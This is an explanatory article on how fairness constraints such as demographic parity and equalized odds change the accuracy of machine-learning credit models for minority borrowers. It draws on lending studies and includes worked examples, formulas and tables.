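# How fairness constraints on lending models affect accuracy for minority borrowers

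## Lending models, fairness constraints and accuracy by group

Credit scoring uses statistical models to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay. Many lenders now build these models with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns linking past borrowers' records to repayment and applies them to new applicants. Approval rates under these models often differ between groups, such as Black and white applicants in the United States. A fairness constraint is a numerical limit on how far a model's approvals or errors may differ between groups. Lenders and researchers usually impose one to help the group with fewer approvals, but the constrained model can still misclassify more members of that group than the baseline (unconstrained) model.

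In *Not So Fair*, Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023) simulated 100,000 loan applicants from 2003 US credit scores, 12 percent of them Black and 88 percent white, and trained a baseline model to predict repayment from credit score and race. The model's approval rates for the two groups differed by 49 percentage points. When they retrained it under a constraint requiring equal approval rates, the gap shrank to less than half a point. But only 34 percent of the Black applicants would have repaid, so a lender that approves a larger share than that must approve some who default. In the simulation, a default lowered the borrower's credit score by 150 points and a repaid loan raised it by 75. Black applicants' scores rose on average under the baseline model and fell under the constrained one.

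### From application to decision

A lender fits a model to records of past loans that ended in repayment or default, then uses the model to score new applicants. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) defines the score as s(X) = P(y = 1 | X), the probability of repayment (y = 1) given the applicant's features X. The lender approves everyone whose score reaches a cutoff.

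The lender's cutoff depends on how much it earns from a repaid loan, g, and how much it loses on a default, l. An applicant with repayment probability p is worth p·g − (1 − p)·l on average, which is positive only when p exceeds l / (l + g). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) considers a lender for whom a wrong approval costs 82/18, or about 4.6 times, as much as a wrong refusal, so the break-even probability is 82 percent. In the paper's data, 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, this matched a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. The paper defines default broadly, as leaving a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days within the following 18 to 24 months. The chance of default on a single new loan at that score was only about 2 percent. Jorgensen and colleagues built their file from the same data, so their 34 percent repayment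 rate uses the same broad definition of default.

A lender can apply a fairness constraint at three points in this pipeline. It can alter the training data, add the constraint during training (as Jorgensen and colleagues did), or adjust the trained model's scores or cutoffs (as Hardt and colleagues did).

### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Every decision falls into one of four cells.

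| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Lender approves | Correct approval (true positive) | False approval (false positive) |
| Lender refuses | False refusal (false negative) | Correct refusal (true negative) |

"Positive" here means a prediction that the applicant will repay. In practice a lender sees only the top row, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

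Three measures follow from the table, and each can be computed separately for each group:

- Accuracy = (correct approvals + correct refusals) / all applicants.
- True positive rate = correct approvals / all who would repay.
- False positive rate = false approvals / all who would default.

In an invented group of 100 applicants, 90 would repay. A model approves 72 of those 90 and 2 of the 10 who would default. Its accuracy is (72 + 8) / 100, or 80 percent, its true positive rate is 80 percent and its false positive rate is 20 percent. In a second group of 100, only 60 would repay. The model approves 48 of them and 8 of the 40 who would default. All three measures are the same as in the first group.

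Two further measures describe the scores before the lender applies a cutoff. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A score is calibrated when it matches the actual repayment rate, so that 80 percent of the applicants given an 80 percent chance of repaying do repay.

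A model can be calibrated overall but not within a group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reports that, in the 2003 data, Black borrowers repaid less often than white borrowers in the same score class. Calibration also does not guarantee a good model. A lender that predicted the average repayment rate for every applicant would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell which applicants were more likely to repay. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a calibrated lending strategy that still discriminates, and compares it to redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit by neighbourhood.

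### Three fairness criteria

Most constraints in the lending literature are versions of three criteria. Write A and B for the two groups.

Demographic parity means equal approval rates:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

Equal opportunity means equal approval rates among the people who would repay, which is to say equal true positive rates:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

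Equalized odds adds a second equation to that one, for the people who would default, so that false positive rates match as well:

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

In practice a constraint usually sets a tolerance, and the two sides may differ by some small amount.

Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. Demographic parity allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. They noted that this can happen unintentionally when the lender has little data on one group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model when the groups repay at different rates. If 90 percent of one group and 60 percent of another would repay, a lender that predicted every outcome correctly would approve those same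 percentages, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds.

A lender can meet equal opportunity with one fixed score cutoff per group, but equalized odds generally requires more because both the true and false positive rates must match across groups. Hardt and colleagues met it by setting two cutoffs per group and randomly approving, with a fixed probability, applicants who scored between them.

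### Why the criteria conflict

The lender's decisions for the two invented groups above satisfy equalized odds exactly, but they violate demographic parity because the lender approves 74 applicants in the first group and 56 in the second. Approved applicants also repay at different rates, with 72 of 74 repaying in the first group (97 percent) and 48 of 56 in the second (86 percent). The model approves the same share of repayers in both groups and the same share of defaulters, but the second group contains four times as many defaulters, so more of them are approved.

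Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put this into one equation. Her subject was the prediction of reoffending, where the "positive" outcome is the bad one, but the algebra carries over to lending:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × true positive rate

Here p is the group's repayment rate and v is the share of its approved applicants who repay. If p differs between two groups and v does not, the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups. A lender could still keep v and the true positive rate equal and let the false positive rate differ. In the example, the lender would have to cut false approvals in the second group from 8 to between 1 and 2 while still approving 48 repayers, which would require the model to predict much better for that group than it does.

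Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for risk scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for borrowers who repay, and equal average scores across groups for those who default. The last two are the counterpart of equalized odds for scores. All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same repayment rate. They can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the repayment rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies however the lender produces the scores, including by human judgement.

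A calibrated score must reflect how often people like the applicant repay. When the model is uncertain, it scores applicants closer to the average for similar people, and that average is lower in a group with a lower repayment rate. Repayers in that group therefore receive lower scores than equally reliable people in other groups.

The result concerns average scores, but a lender acts on a cutoff. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) sets out the conditions under which calibrated scores give equal error rates at a particular cutoff. The proof also assumes a fixed population. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out that later work has shown the conflict can disappear once decisions change who is creditworthy.

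A lender can also keep its calibrated scores and equalize approval rates or error rates by applying a different cutoff to each group. Two applicants with the same estimated probability of repaying can then receive different decisions because of their group, and US law generally bars lenders from using race in a credit decision.

### Four meanings of "accuracy cost"

Claims that fairness constraints cost accuracy, or that they cost almost none, often concern different quantities. Four of them need separating.

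Studies most often report overall accuracy. In an experiment by Jorgensen and colleagues, the overall accuracy of a decision-tree model fell from 88.18 percent to 84.66 percent under demographic parity and to 86.59 percent under equal opportunity. They concluded that the constrained models "still perform reasonably well".

Accuracy within the minority group can change very differently from overall accuracy. Black applicants made up 12 percent of that file. If the whole 3.5-point loss had occurred among them, their accuracy rate would have fallen by about 29 points; if it had occurred among white applicants, the rate for white applicants would have fallen by about 4 points. The overall figure is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether a constraint harms the people it is meant to help.

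Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but they cost a lender different amounts, so lender profit is a third quantity to measure. Approving all 100 people in the first invented group would be 90 percent accurate, compared with 80 percent for the model. But if each default costs 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns, approving everyone earns the equivalent of about 44 repaid loans, while using the model earns about 63. Kozodoi and colleagues therefore argue for measuring the "cost of fairness" in profit. Hardt and colleagues did so with the 2003 scores, using as a benchmark the profit a lender could make by setting the best cutoff for each racial group. They found that a single cutoff for everyone kept 99.3 percent of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8 percent, equalized odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent.

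In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled harm to borrowers through changes in credit score. They used the values that Jorgensen and colleagues later adopted, a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default, so a loan raises the borrower's expected score whenever the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even only at 80 percent. Between two thirds and 80 percent, a loan loses the lender money but still helps the average borrower, while below two thirds both lose. With that lender, demographic parity increased lending to Black borrowers so much that their average score fell. This did not happen with a more cautious lender, which lost ten times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. Liu, Dean and colleagues assumed that a refusal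 leaves an applicant's score unchanged, so their model omits any direct harm from being turned away.

A lender's accuracy can rise while applicants are harmed. Valdrighi and colleagues showed that when a lender measures its loss by accuracy, its results may improve after deployment because applicants have become less creditworthy. Correct refusals count towards accuracy, and applicants whose finances have collapsed are easy to refuse correctly.

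### Minority and disadvantaged groups

For training a model, a minority is a group with few members in the data. A disadvantaged group has worse outcomes, such as fewer approvals or more defaults. Black applicants in the 2003 data are both a minority and disadvantaged. Asian applicants are also a minority in that data, but those who would repay their loans qualified far more easily than Black applicants who would.

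The effect of fairness constraints on a disadvantaged group can depend on the group's share of applicants. Jorgensen and colleagues also generated datasets in which the group made up 50 or 88 percent of applicants, without changing its credit scores or repayment rate. When the group made up 12 percent of applicants, most constraints left it clearly worse off than the baseline model did. At 88 percent, the constrained and baseline models had nearly the same effect on its credit scores.

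## Why credit models predict minority borrowers less well before any constraint

A credit model can be less accurate for minority applicants than for others even without a fairness constraint. Researchers call this differential validity. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, define it as a difference between groups in how strongly a screening criterion, such as a credit score, correlates with a later outcome, such as default.

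Differential validity means that a model ranks borrowers less accurately in one group than in another, which is different from miscalibration. If a model scored every member of a group ten points too low, it would be miscalibrated for that group, but it would still rank the members in the right order, and the group's AUC would not change. The lender could fix the error by adding ten points to each member's score. Noise puts borrowers in the wrong order, and no group-wide correction can fix that.

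Researchers usually give three explanations for the gap. Minority borrowers' credit files may contain little information, or information that predicts repayment poorly. A model fitted mostly to majority borrowers may miss patterns specific to a smaller group, a problem known as aggregation bias. Past refusals may also have left minority borrowers with few loans on which to build a repayment record. Lenders can refit a model fairly easily, but refitting does not supply years of missing credit history.

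### The size of the gap

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, merged credit bureau records for 50 million US consumers with property deeds and a marketing database, then studied people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses and put all minorities into one group. They defined low-income applicants as those in the bottom quarter by estimated income.

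Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on (the selective labels problem), so Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years of applying. This is an imperfect substitute for mortgage delinquency. Among approved applicants, only 42 percent of those who fell behind on another loan also fell behind on their mortgage, and the measure detected 35 percent of mortgage delinquencies.

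On this measure, the score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, about 7 percent lower. This means that if we pick one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted at random from the same group, the score ranks the defaulter higher about 14 percent of the time in the non-minority group and about 20 percent of the time in the minority group. The AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants, about 9 percent lower.

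The gap was smaller when Blattner and Nelson used borrowers' self-reported race, with AUCs of 0.789 and 0.764. But that check covered only approved mortgages, and they found that gaps tend to be smaller among approved borrowers than among all applicants.

When a lender applies a cutoff, less accurate scores lead to more wrong decisions. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) built default models from US credit records for 2000 to 2021 and found that they also predicted less well in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. With a single cutoff, creditworthy residents of those neighbourhoods were about 6 percentage points less likely to be classified as creditworthy than creditworthy people elsewhere. Part of that difference may arise because scores in poorer areas are lower on average, rather than because they are less accurate.

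### What refitting the model changes

To separate faults in the model from faults in the data, Blattner and Nelson split the prediction error into parts. Let θ be an applicant's true probability of default and f(X) the prediction of one model trained on everyone's current credit reports, X. Let f_g(X) be the prediction of a model trained only on the applicant's group, and f*_g(X*) the prediction of a group-specific model with all the data that could possibly help. In slightly condensed form, their equation is:

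f(X) − θ = [f(X) − f_g(X)] + [f_g(X) − f*_g(X*)] + [f*_g(X*) − θ]

The three brackets are, in order:

- Approximation error, which includes aggregation bias. Fitting a separate model to each group would remove it.
- Data error, which comes from thin files or missing records. Only better data would remove it.
- Irreducible error, which remains even with ideal data because some defaults follow from events that nobody could have predicted.

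Blattner and Nelson then trained their own models on a sample of 364,979 mortgage applicants, 22.9 percent of them minority, using up to 219 credit report variables. They compared logistic regression, the traditional method in credit scoring, with random forest and XGBoost, two machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees. For each method, they tried fitting a separate model for each group, and reweighting the training data so that minority and non-minority applicants counted equally.

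| Model | AUC, non-minority | AUC, minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore alone | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| Logistic regression, one model for everyone | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.049 |
| XGBoost, one model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost, reweighted data | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

Neither fix made much difference. XGBoost predicted repayment better for minority applicants than VantageScore did for non-minority applicants, but it improved predictions for non-minority applicants almost as much, so most of the accuracy gap remained.

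Separate models help when the same credit record implies a different risk in different groups. Blattner and Nelson found little sign of this, since the models for each group used similar variables in similar ways. But their sample contained about 84,000 minority applicants, and aggregation bias could matter much more to a lender with only a few hundred. Combining all minorities into one category could also hide a poor fit for a small group within it.

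### Thin files and past refusals

The contents of the credit files explained much more. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. A past default also made future defaults harder to predict. The AUC was 0.82 for applicants with clean files and 0.72 for those who had once been at least 90 days overdue, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have been that far overdue.

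Blattner and Nelson divided applicants into nine categories by the thickness of their credit files, their default history and whether they had held a mortgage. Differences in how the groups were spread across these categories accounted for 46 percent of the AUC gap between minority and non-minority applicants, and 53 percent of the gap between lower-income and higher-income applicants.

The rest of the gap lay mostly among people with clean files. For thin, clean files, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants, so the score was worse at predicting a minority borrower's first default. Blattner and Nelson suspected that minority borrowers often used lenders that do not report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday loan records did not narrow the gap. They think the remaining gap may be irreducible because minority and low-income workers' earnings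 are more exposed to recessions, though their evidence for this is only suggestive. They did not test bank-account data, which might show unstable income that a credit report misses.

Past refusals help to explain why some files are thin. An applicant who is refused a loan cannot build a record of repaying it, so the next lender has less information about them. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", meaning that unequal access to credit in one period produces unequal information in the next. They propose the mechanism but do not measure how much of the gap it causes.

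In a preliminary study, *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, English and colleagues (2025) linked credit records for more than 20 million people to census and tax data. Over 90 percent of American adults had a credit file, and this share varied little between groups. Black and white borrowers opened similar numbers of accounts in their early twenties, but by their mid-twenties the numbers had diverged and the gap in credit scores had widened.

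Weak demand for credit does not seem to be the reason. Black borrowers applied for credit more often than white borrowers and used a larger share of their card limits. They also owed nearly twice as much in student loans in 2020, and students can get those loans whatever their credit score. But Bakker and colleagues also found that differences in repayment appeared soon after people first borrowed. The cycle may therefore often begin when a borrower misses a payment on an early loan and lenders then refuse further credit, which keeps the borrower's file thin.

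### Who gains from machine learning

If limited credit histories cause much of the accuracy gap between minority and other borrowers, a more powerful algorithm should improve predictions without closing it. Two large studies of the move to machine learning appear to have conflicting findings on how it affects minority borrowers.

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) used data on 9.4 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013 to predict whether each borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. It compared two logistic regression models with a random forest. The random forest was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.863 compared with 0.857 for the better logistic model.

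They also proved that a more flexible model spreads its predictions around the same average. If a simple model gives two borrowers a 2 percent chance of default each, a more flexible one might give them 1 and 3 percent, making one look safer and the other riskier. According to the Stone Centre's *Predictably unequal?*, a short summary of the study, about 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers looked safer under the random forest, compared with about 50 percent of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

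Most of the random forest's improvement in AUC over logistic regression came from its ability to fit more complicated relationships between income, credit score and default. A flexible model might also produce the result above by working out a borrower's race from other variables, and the random forest was slightly better than logistic regression at predicting which borrowers were Black or Hispanic. But when Fuster and colleagues added race to the models directly, it accounted for only about a tenth of the improvement.

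They then simulated a competitive market in which lenders set interest rates from these predictions. The random forest raised the share of Black borrowers who could get a mortgage from 77.7 to 79.3 percent, a larger increase than for white borrowers. It also raised the average interest rate for Black borrowers from 0.02 percentage points above the market average to 0.06 points above it, and made rates more unequal among Black borrowers.

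In *Algorithmic Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021), Bono, Croxson and Giles of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority simulated a similar change on the credit files of 800,000 UK borrowers. They compared accuracy and error rates for groups defined by race, gender and other protected traits. Machine learning was more accurate overall, and it neither amplified nor removed the existing differences between groups.

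The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Fuster and colleagues counted the borrowers whose predicted risk went up, while Bono and colleagues asked whether the predictions were wrong more often for some groups. A model can raise the predicted risk of many Black borrowers and still become more accurate for Black borrowers as a group, if those borrowers were riskier than the old model implied. Blattner and Nelson's results on US data support this reading. Their gap in AUC was 0.049 with logistic regression and 0.047 with XGBoost, close to the British finding.

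The studies also used different data, since Fuster and colleagues looked only at people who received mortgages in the years just after the financial crisis, while Bono and colleagues used general credit files from another country. Neither comparison shows how much these differences matter.

A more recent test also suggests that the choice of algorithm is not the main cause. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, applied logistic regression, two tree-based methods and a neural network to US mortgage application records, without using race as an input. Prediction errors were uneven across protected groups in all four models. The models appear to predict whether a lender denied the application rather than whether a borrower defaulted, so the result is only indirect evidence about creditworthiness.

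### How noise pulls scores towards the average

Blattner and Nelson's model of mortgage lending puts a size on the pull that uncertainty exerts towards the group average. If the credit score is the lender's only information, its best estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness is:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = V / (V + N)

V is the variance of true creditworthiness within the group and N is the variance of the noise in the score. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. With their estimates of V and N, w is about 0.98 for non-minority applicants and 0.87 for minority applicants, so the group average gets a weight of about 2 percent for non-minority applicants and 13 percent for minority applicants. A lender that never uses race can produce a similar effect by pulling its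 estimates for applicants with thin files towards the average for people with similar files.

Noise can also make a score appear to favour minority borrowers. Bakker and colleagues found that, among people with a credit score of 650, 61 percent of Black borrowers and 47 percent of white borrowers became delinquent within four years. Yet Black borrowers who avoided delinquency had scores about 40 points lower than white borrowers who did. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that noise alone can produce different default rates at the same score. When a group's average is lower and its scores are noisy, more of its high scorers have high scores because of error. The difference in delinquency should then be largest at high scores, as Bakker and colleagues found. They attribute it, however, to differences in repayment that credit files do not capture.

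More precise scores can therefore help some borrowers and hurt others. In Blattner and Nelson's model, giving minority applicants scores as precise as those of non-minority applicants raised their approval rate from 37.4 to 45.4 percent, which closed about half of the gap between the two groups. It also reduced both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The same change for low-income applicants raised approvals by less than one percentage point, partly because better information also exposed risky borrowers whom lenders had been approving.

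A fairness constraint changes how many people the lender approves without adding any information about them. In the second invented group of 100 applicants described earlier, the lender approved 56 and refused 44, including 12 who would have repaid. To match the 74 approvals in the first group, it must approve 18 more. With perfect information, it would choose all 12 repayers and 6 defaulters. If the refused applicants' scores were too close to the average for the lender to tell them apart, it would be choosing at random and could expect about 5 repayers and 13 defaulters.

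## How a fairness constraint changes who is misjudged

Extra approvals can make a model more or less accurate for a group, depending on how likely the newly approved applicants are to repay. Suppose a lender approves one more applicant, whose probability of repaying is p. Approving is the correct decision with probability p, and refusing would have been correct with probability 1 − p. The expected number of correct decisions therefore changes by:

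p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Approving an applicant who would otherwise be rejected raises the lender's expected accuracy when p, the applicant's chance of repaying, is above one half. It changes expected profit by pg − (1 − p)l, where g is the gain on a repaid loan and l is the loss on a default, so the lender breaks even when p equals l / (g + l). If l is four times g, the break-even point is 0.8, and a lender that approves an applicant with a 0.7 chance of repaying can expect to become more accurate but less profitable.

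Accuracy and profit give the same cutoff only when the gain from a repaid loan, g, equals the loss from a default, l. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that maximizing accuracy is the same as maximizing profit with a break-even point of one half. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* derives a more general cutoff that includes the effects of refusals. If a correct refusal has value b and a false refusal does harm c, the cutoff is (l + b) / (g + l + b + c). Counting the harm to creditworthy applicants who are refused therefore lowers the cutoff.

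### A worked example

In this example, two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and the model estimates everyone's repayment probability correctly. The last two columns apply the formulas above, with g = 1 and l = 4.

| Repayment probability | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Correct decisions gained per approval | Profit per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 200 | +0.9 | +0.75 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 200 | +0.7 | +0.25 |
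| 0.7 | 100 | 200 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 200 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 200 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

With a cutoff of 0.8, the lender approves the top two bands, which make up 80 percent of A and 40 percent of B. To reach demographic parity by raising B's approval rate to 80 percent, it must also approve B's 0.7 and 0.5 bands.

A second lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, so its cutoff is 0.5. It approves 96 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B. To raise B's approval rate to 96 percent, it must approve 160 of the 200 people in B's lowest band. The table shows the results for group B at each lender.

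| Group B | First lender, baseline (40% approved) | First lender, parity (80%) | Second lender, baseline (80%) | Second lender, parity (96%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False approvals | 40 | 200 | 200 | 312 |
| False refusals | 300 | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 74% | 74% | 67.6% |
| Profit on B | +200 | −200 | +400 | +336 |

The same constraint raises B's accuracy by 8 points at the first lender and lowers it by 6.4 points at the second because the lenders start with different cutoffs. A cautious lender refuses many people who would probably repay, so approving some of them corrects more errors than it creates. A lender that already approves everyone with at least an even chance of repaying can add only people who will probably default.

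Standard classification software predicts repayment when its probability is above one half, and Jorgensen and colleagues trained their models with such software. A constraint that raises minority approvals in such an experiment will tend to lower minority accuracy, even if the same constraint would raise that accuracy at a bank with a stricter cutoff. The bank's higher accuracy could be just as misleading, since defaults in B rise fivefold at the first lender.

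The example also assumes that the model ranks B's applicants correctly. Suppose instead that it could not distinguish between the 600 applicants the first lender refused. Their average chance of repaying is 0.5, so approving 400 of them at random would leave B's accuracy at 66 percent. Defaults would rise to 240 and profit would fall to −400. Differential validity therefore makes the same constraint more expensive and removes the gain in accuracy.

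### Separate cutoffs for each group

A single cutoff usually produces unequal error rates across groups, even when every probability is exact. With a cutoff of 0.8, the first lender approves 87 percent of the people in A who would repay and 55 percent of those in B. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls this the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the cutoff, including people far from it, so it depends on how risk is distributed across the whole group. Unequal error rates therefore do not show that the lender applied a different standard to each group.

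To meet equal opportunity without changing A, the first lender would have to approve about 744 of B's 1,000 applicants. It would lose about 117 on B, compared with 200 under demographic parity.

In both cases the lender adds B's applicants in order of repayment probability, highest first. This maximizes expected repayments for a given approval rate. If a lender approves someone with a 0.6 chance of repaying and refuses someone in the same group with a 0.7 chance, swapping them raises expected repayments without changing the approval rate. Repeating such swaps leads to a single cutoff in each group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that such cutoff rules are optimal under several fairness constraints, including when the constraint allows some tolerance. The result also holds when the total number of people selected is limited, which in lending would mean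 a limited number of loans.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend this to a much wider range of fairness measures. They study the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules that can't be improved on profit or fairness without doing worse on the other. They prove that every rule on the frontier applies one cutoff per group to the repayment probability. This holds whether the lender alters the data, the training or the finished model. Their proof covers one fairness measure at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds, which requires two rates to match across groups.

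### Levelling down

The first lender could also reach parity by keeping B's approval rate at 40 percent and cutting A's from 80 to 40 percent, approving only 400 of the 500 people in A's top band. This is levelling down, which makes groups equal by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Accuracy in A falls from 81.8 to 51.8 percent, and 350 people who would have repaid no longer get loans.

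Levelling down also costs this lender less. It reduces profit by 150, while raising B's approval rate to 80 percent reduces profit by 400. If the groups are equally large, the most profitable way to reach parity is to approve 50 percent of each, which lowers A's approval rate by 30 points and raises B's by 10.

When B is small, mistakes about its members cost the lender little in total. If B makes up less than one seventh of applicants, the lender profits most by leaving A at 80 percent and raising B to match. Almost all the new false approvals then go to minority applicants. This may help explain why the constraints that Jorgensen and colleagues tested did more harm to the disadvantaged group when it was small.

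Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why levelling down is so common. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates but doesn't set their level, and developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing the decisions with the least certain predictions, in both groups, reduces accuracy least. In the example, the second lender could refuse the 60 people in A's 0.5 band with no expected loss of accuracy. That would narrow the gap by 6 points, but half of them would have repaid.

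Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether common software does this by running the introductory example for Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on census data about income. They imposed three constraints in turn, and each one improved the relevant rate for the worse-off sex and reduced it for the other. They found the same pattern with a code sample from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit. Developers can easily miss this because they often report only the difference between two groups' rates, which doesn't show whether one group's rate rose or the other's fell.

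A cut to A's approvals is not always levelling down in this strict sense. If a lender has money for only a fixed number of loans, refusing someone in A can free the money for a loan to someone in B. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to cuts that do nothing to help the other group, and the moral case against such cuts is strongest when the lender could have avoided them.

Under some fairness measures, the most profitable lending rule can refuse a group's strongest applicants and approve weaker ones. Wilms and Heitz simulated a measure that compares the average benefit of decisions across groups, counting a repaid loan as +1 for the borrower and a default as −1. The lender broke even at a repayment probability of one third, so some loans were profitable but harmed borrowers on average. For most levels of fairness, the most profitable rule approved one group's applicants below a cutoff repayment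 probability and refused those above it. Refusing the strongest applicants lowered that group's average benefit to match the other's. This cannot happen under demographic parity, which counts every approval the same.

### Equalized odds from a finished model

Hardt and colleagues' method for equalized odds changes the decisions based on a model's scores without changing the model. It starts with each group's ROC curve, which plots the share of repayers approved (the true positive rate) against the share of defaulters approved (the false positive rate) at every possible cutoff. The area under this curve is the AUC. A strict cutoff gives a point near the bottom left, where the lender approves almost nobody, and a lenient one gives a point near the top right. If a score predicts repayment better in one group, that group's curve is higher, because the lender can approve more of its repayers while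 approving the same share of its defaulters.

Equal opportunity requires only that the lender choose points at the same height on each group's curve, while equalized odds requires the same point for both groups. The curves might meet only at the two ends, where the lender approves everyone or no one.

A lender can reach points below a group's curve by making some decisions at random, but not points above it. Both groups can therefore share only points that lie under both curves. If the curve for the group that the model predicts less accurately is lower throughout, that curve is the limit for both groups.

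Suppose a score lets a lender approve 80 percent of repayers and 20 percent of defaulters in the better-predicted group. In the other group, approving 20 percent of defaulters allows it to approve only 60 percent of repayers. The lender settles on 60 and 20 percent for both. No single cutoff gives that result in the better-predicted group, so it uses two:

- A strict cutoff, above which it approves everyone. This covers 50 percent of repayers and 10 percent of defaulters.
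- A lenient cutoff, below which it refuses everyone. The people above it include 90 percent of repayers and 50 percent of defaulters.

In this group, 40 percent of the repayers and 40 percent of the defaulters have scores between the two cutoffs. The lender approves a random quarter of them, which raises each approval rate by 10 percentage points, to 60 percent for repayers and 20 percent for defaulters. It therefore refuses a quarter of the repayers it would otherwise have approved in this group, while approving the same number of defaulters. Two people with the same score can receive different decisions, and someone can be refused while a person in the same group with a lower score is approved.

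The randomness is cruder when the lender has only the model's yes-or-no decisions, not its scores. Hardt and colleagues then choose the probability of approval after a "yes" and after a "no" for each of the two groups. They show that finding the best four probabilities is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. In the example, the lender would approve 73 percent of the better-predicted group's "yes" cases and 7 percent of its "no" cases.

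In the 2003 credit score data, scores predicted repayment better for white borrowers than for the other three groups. Hardt and colleagues found that equalized odds led to more cautious lending than equal opportunity, and made it slightly harder for applicants who would repay to get a loan in every group, including minority groups.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" defends equalized odds partly by the incentives it creates. Under a single cutoff, a lender has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group, even when poor predictions lead it to reject creditworthy members of that group. Equalized odds requires equal error rates across groups, so poor predictions for one group limit how accurately the lender can judge applicants from every group. This gives the lender a reason to collect better data. How well this works depends on whether better data exists, and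 a single lender can do little about thin credit files.

### Constraints imposed during training

A lender can also build the constraint into the model's training. One common method, from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training runs, so it works with almost any type of model. Jorgensen and colleagues used this method for their loan models.

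The method looks for a mixture of models, Q, with the fewest errors among those that satisfy the constraint. It combines errors and constraint violations in one expression, called a Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λₖ × [violationₖ(Q) − toleranceₖ]

Each λₖ is a penalty on one part of the constraint, such as "B's approval rate is too far below the average". The algorithm looks for a balance point, where no other mixture would lower L and no other penalties would raise it. It proceeds as follows:

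1. Train an ordinary model, with no net penalty on either group.
2. Measure the approval rates on the training data, and raise the penalties on any part of the constraint that the model violates.
3. Convert the penalties into a cost for approving and a cost for refusing each past borrower.
4. Train a new model to minimize the total cost, then return to step 2.
5. Stop when the average of all the models so far is close enough to the balance point. For each new applicant, pick one of those models at random and use its decision.

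The third step has the largest effect. In ordinary training, each wrong decision carries a penalty of 1. Under demographic parity, the algorithm adds δ to the penalty for approving anyone in a given group. If δ is −0.4 for group B, a past repayment in B counts 1.4 times in training and a past default counts 0.6 times. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays. If the model can see group membership, it should approve the applicant when the expected penalty for approving, (1 − p) + δ, is less than the expected penalty for rejecting, p. The cutoff for p therefore becomes (1 + δ) / 2, which is 0.3 for B instead of 0.5.

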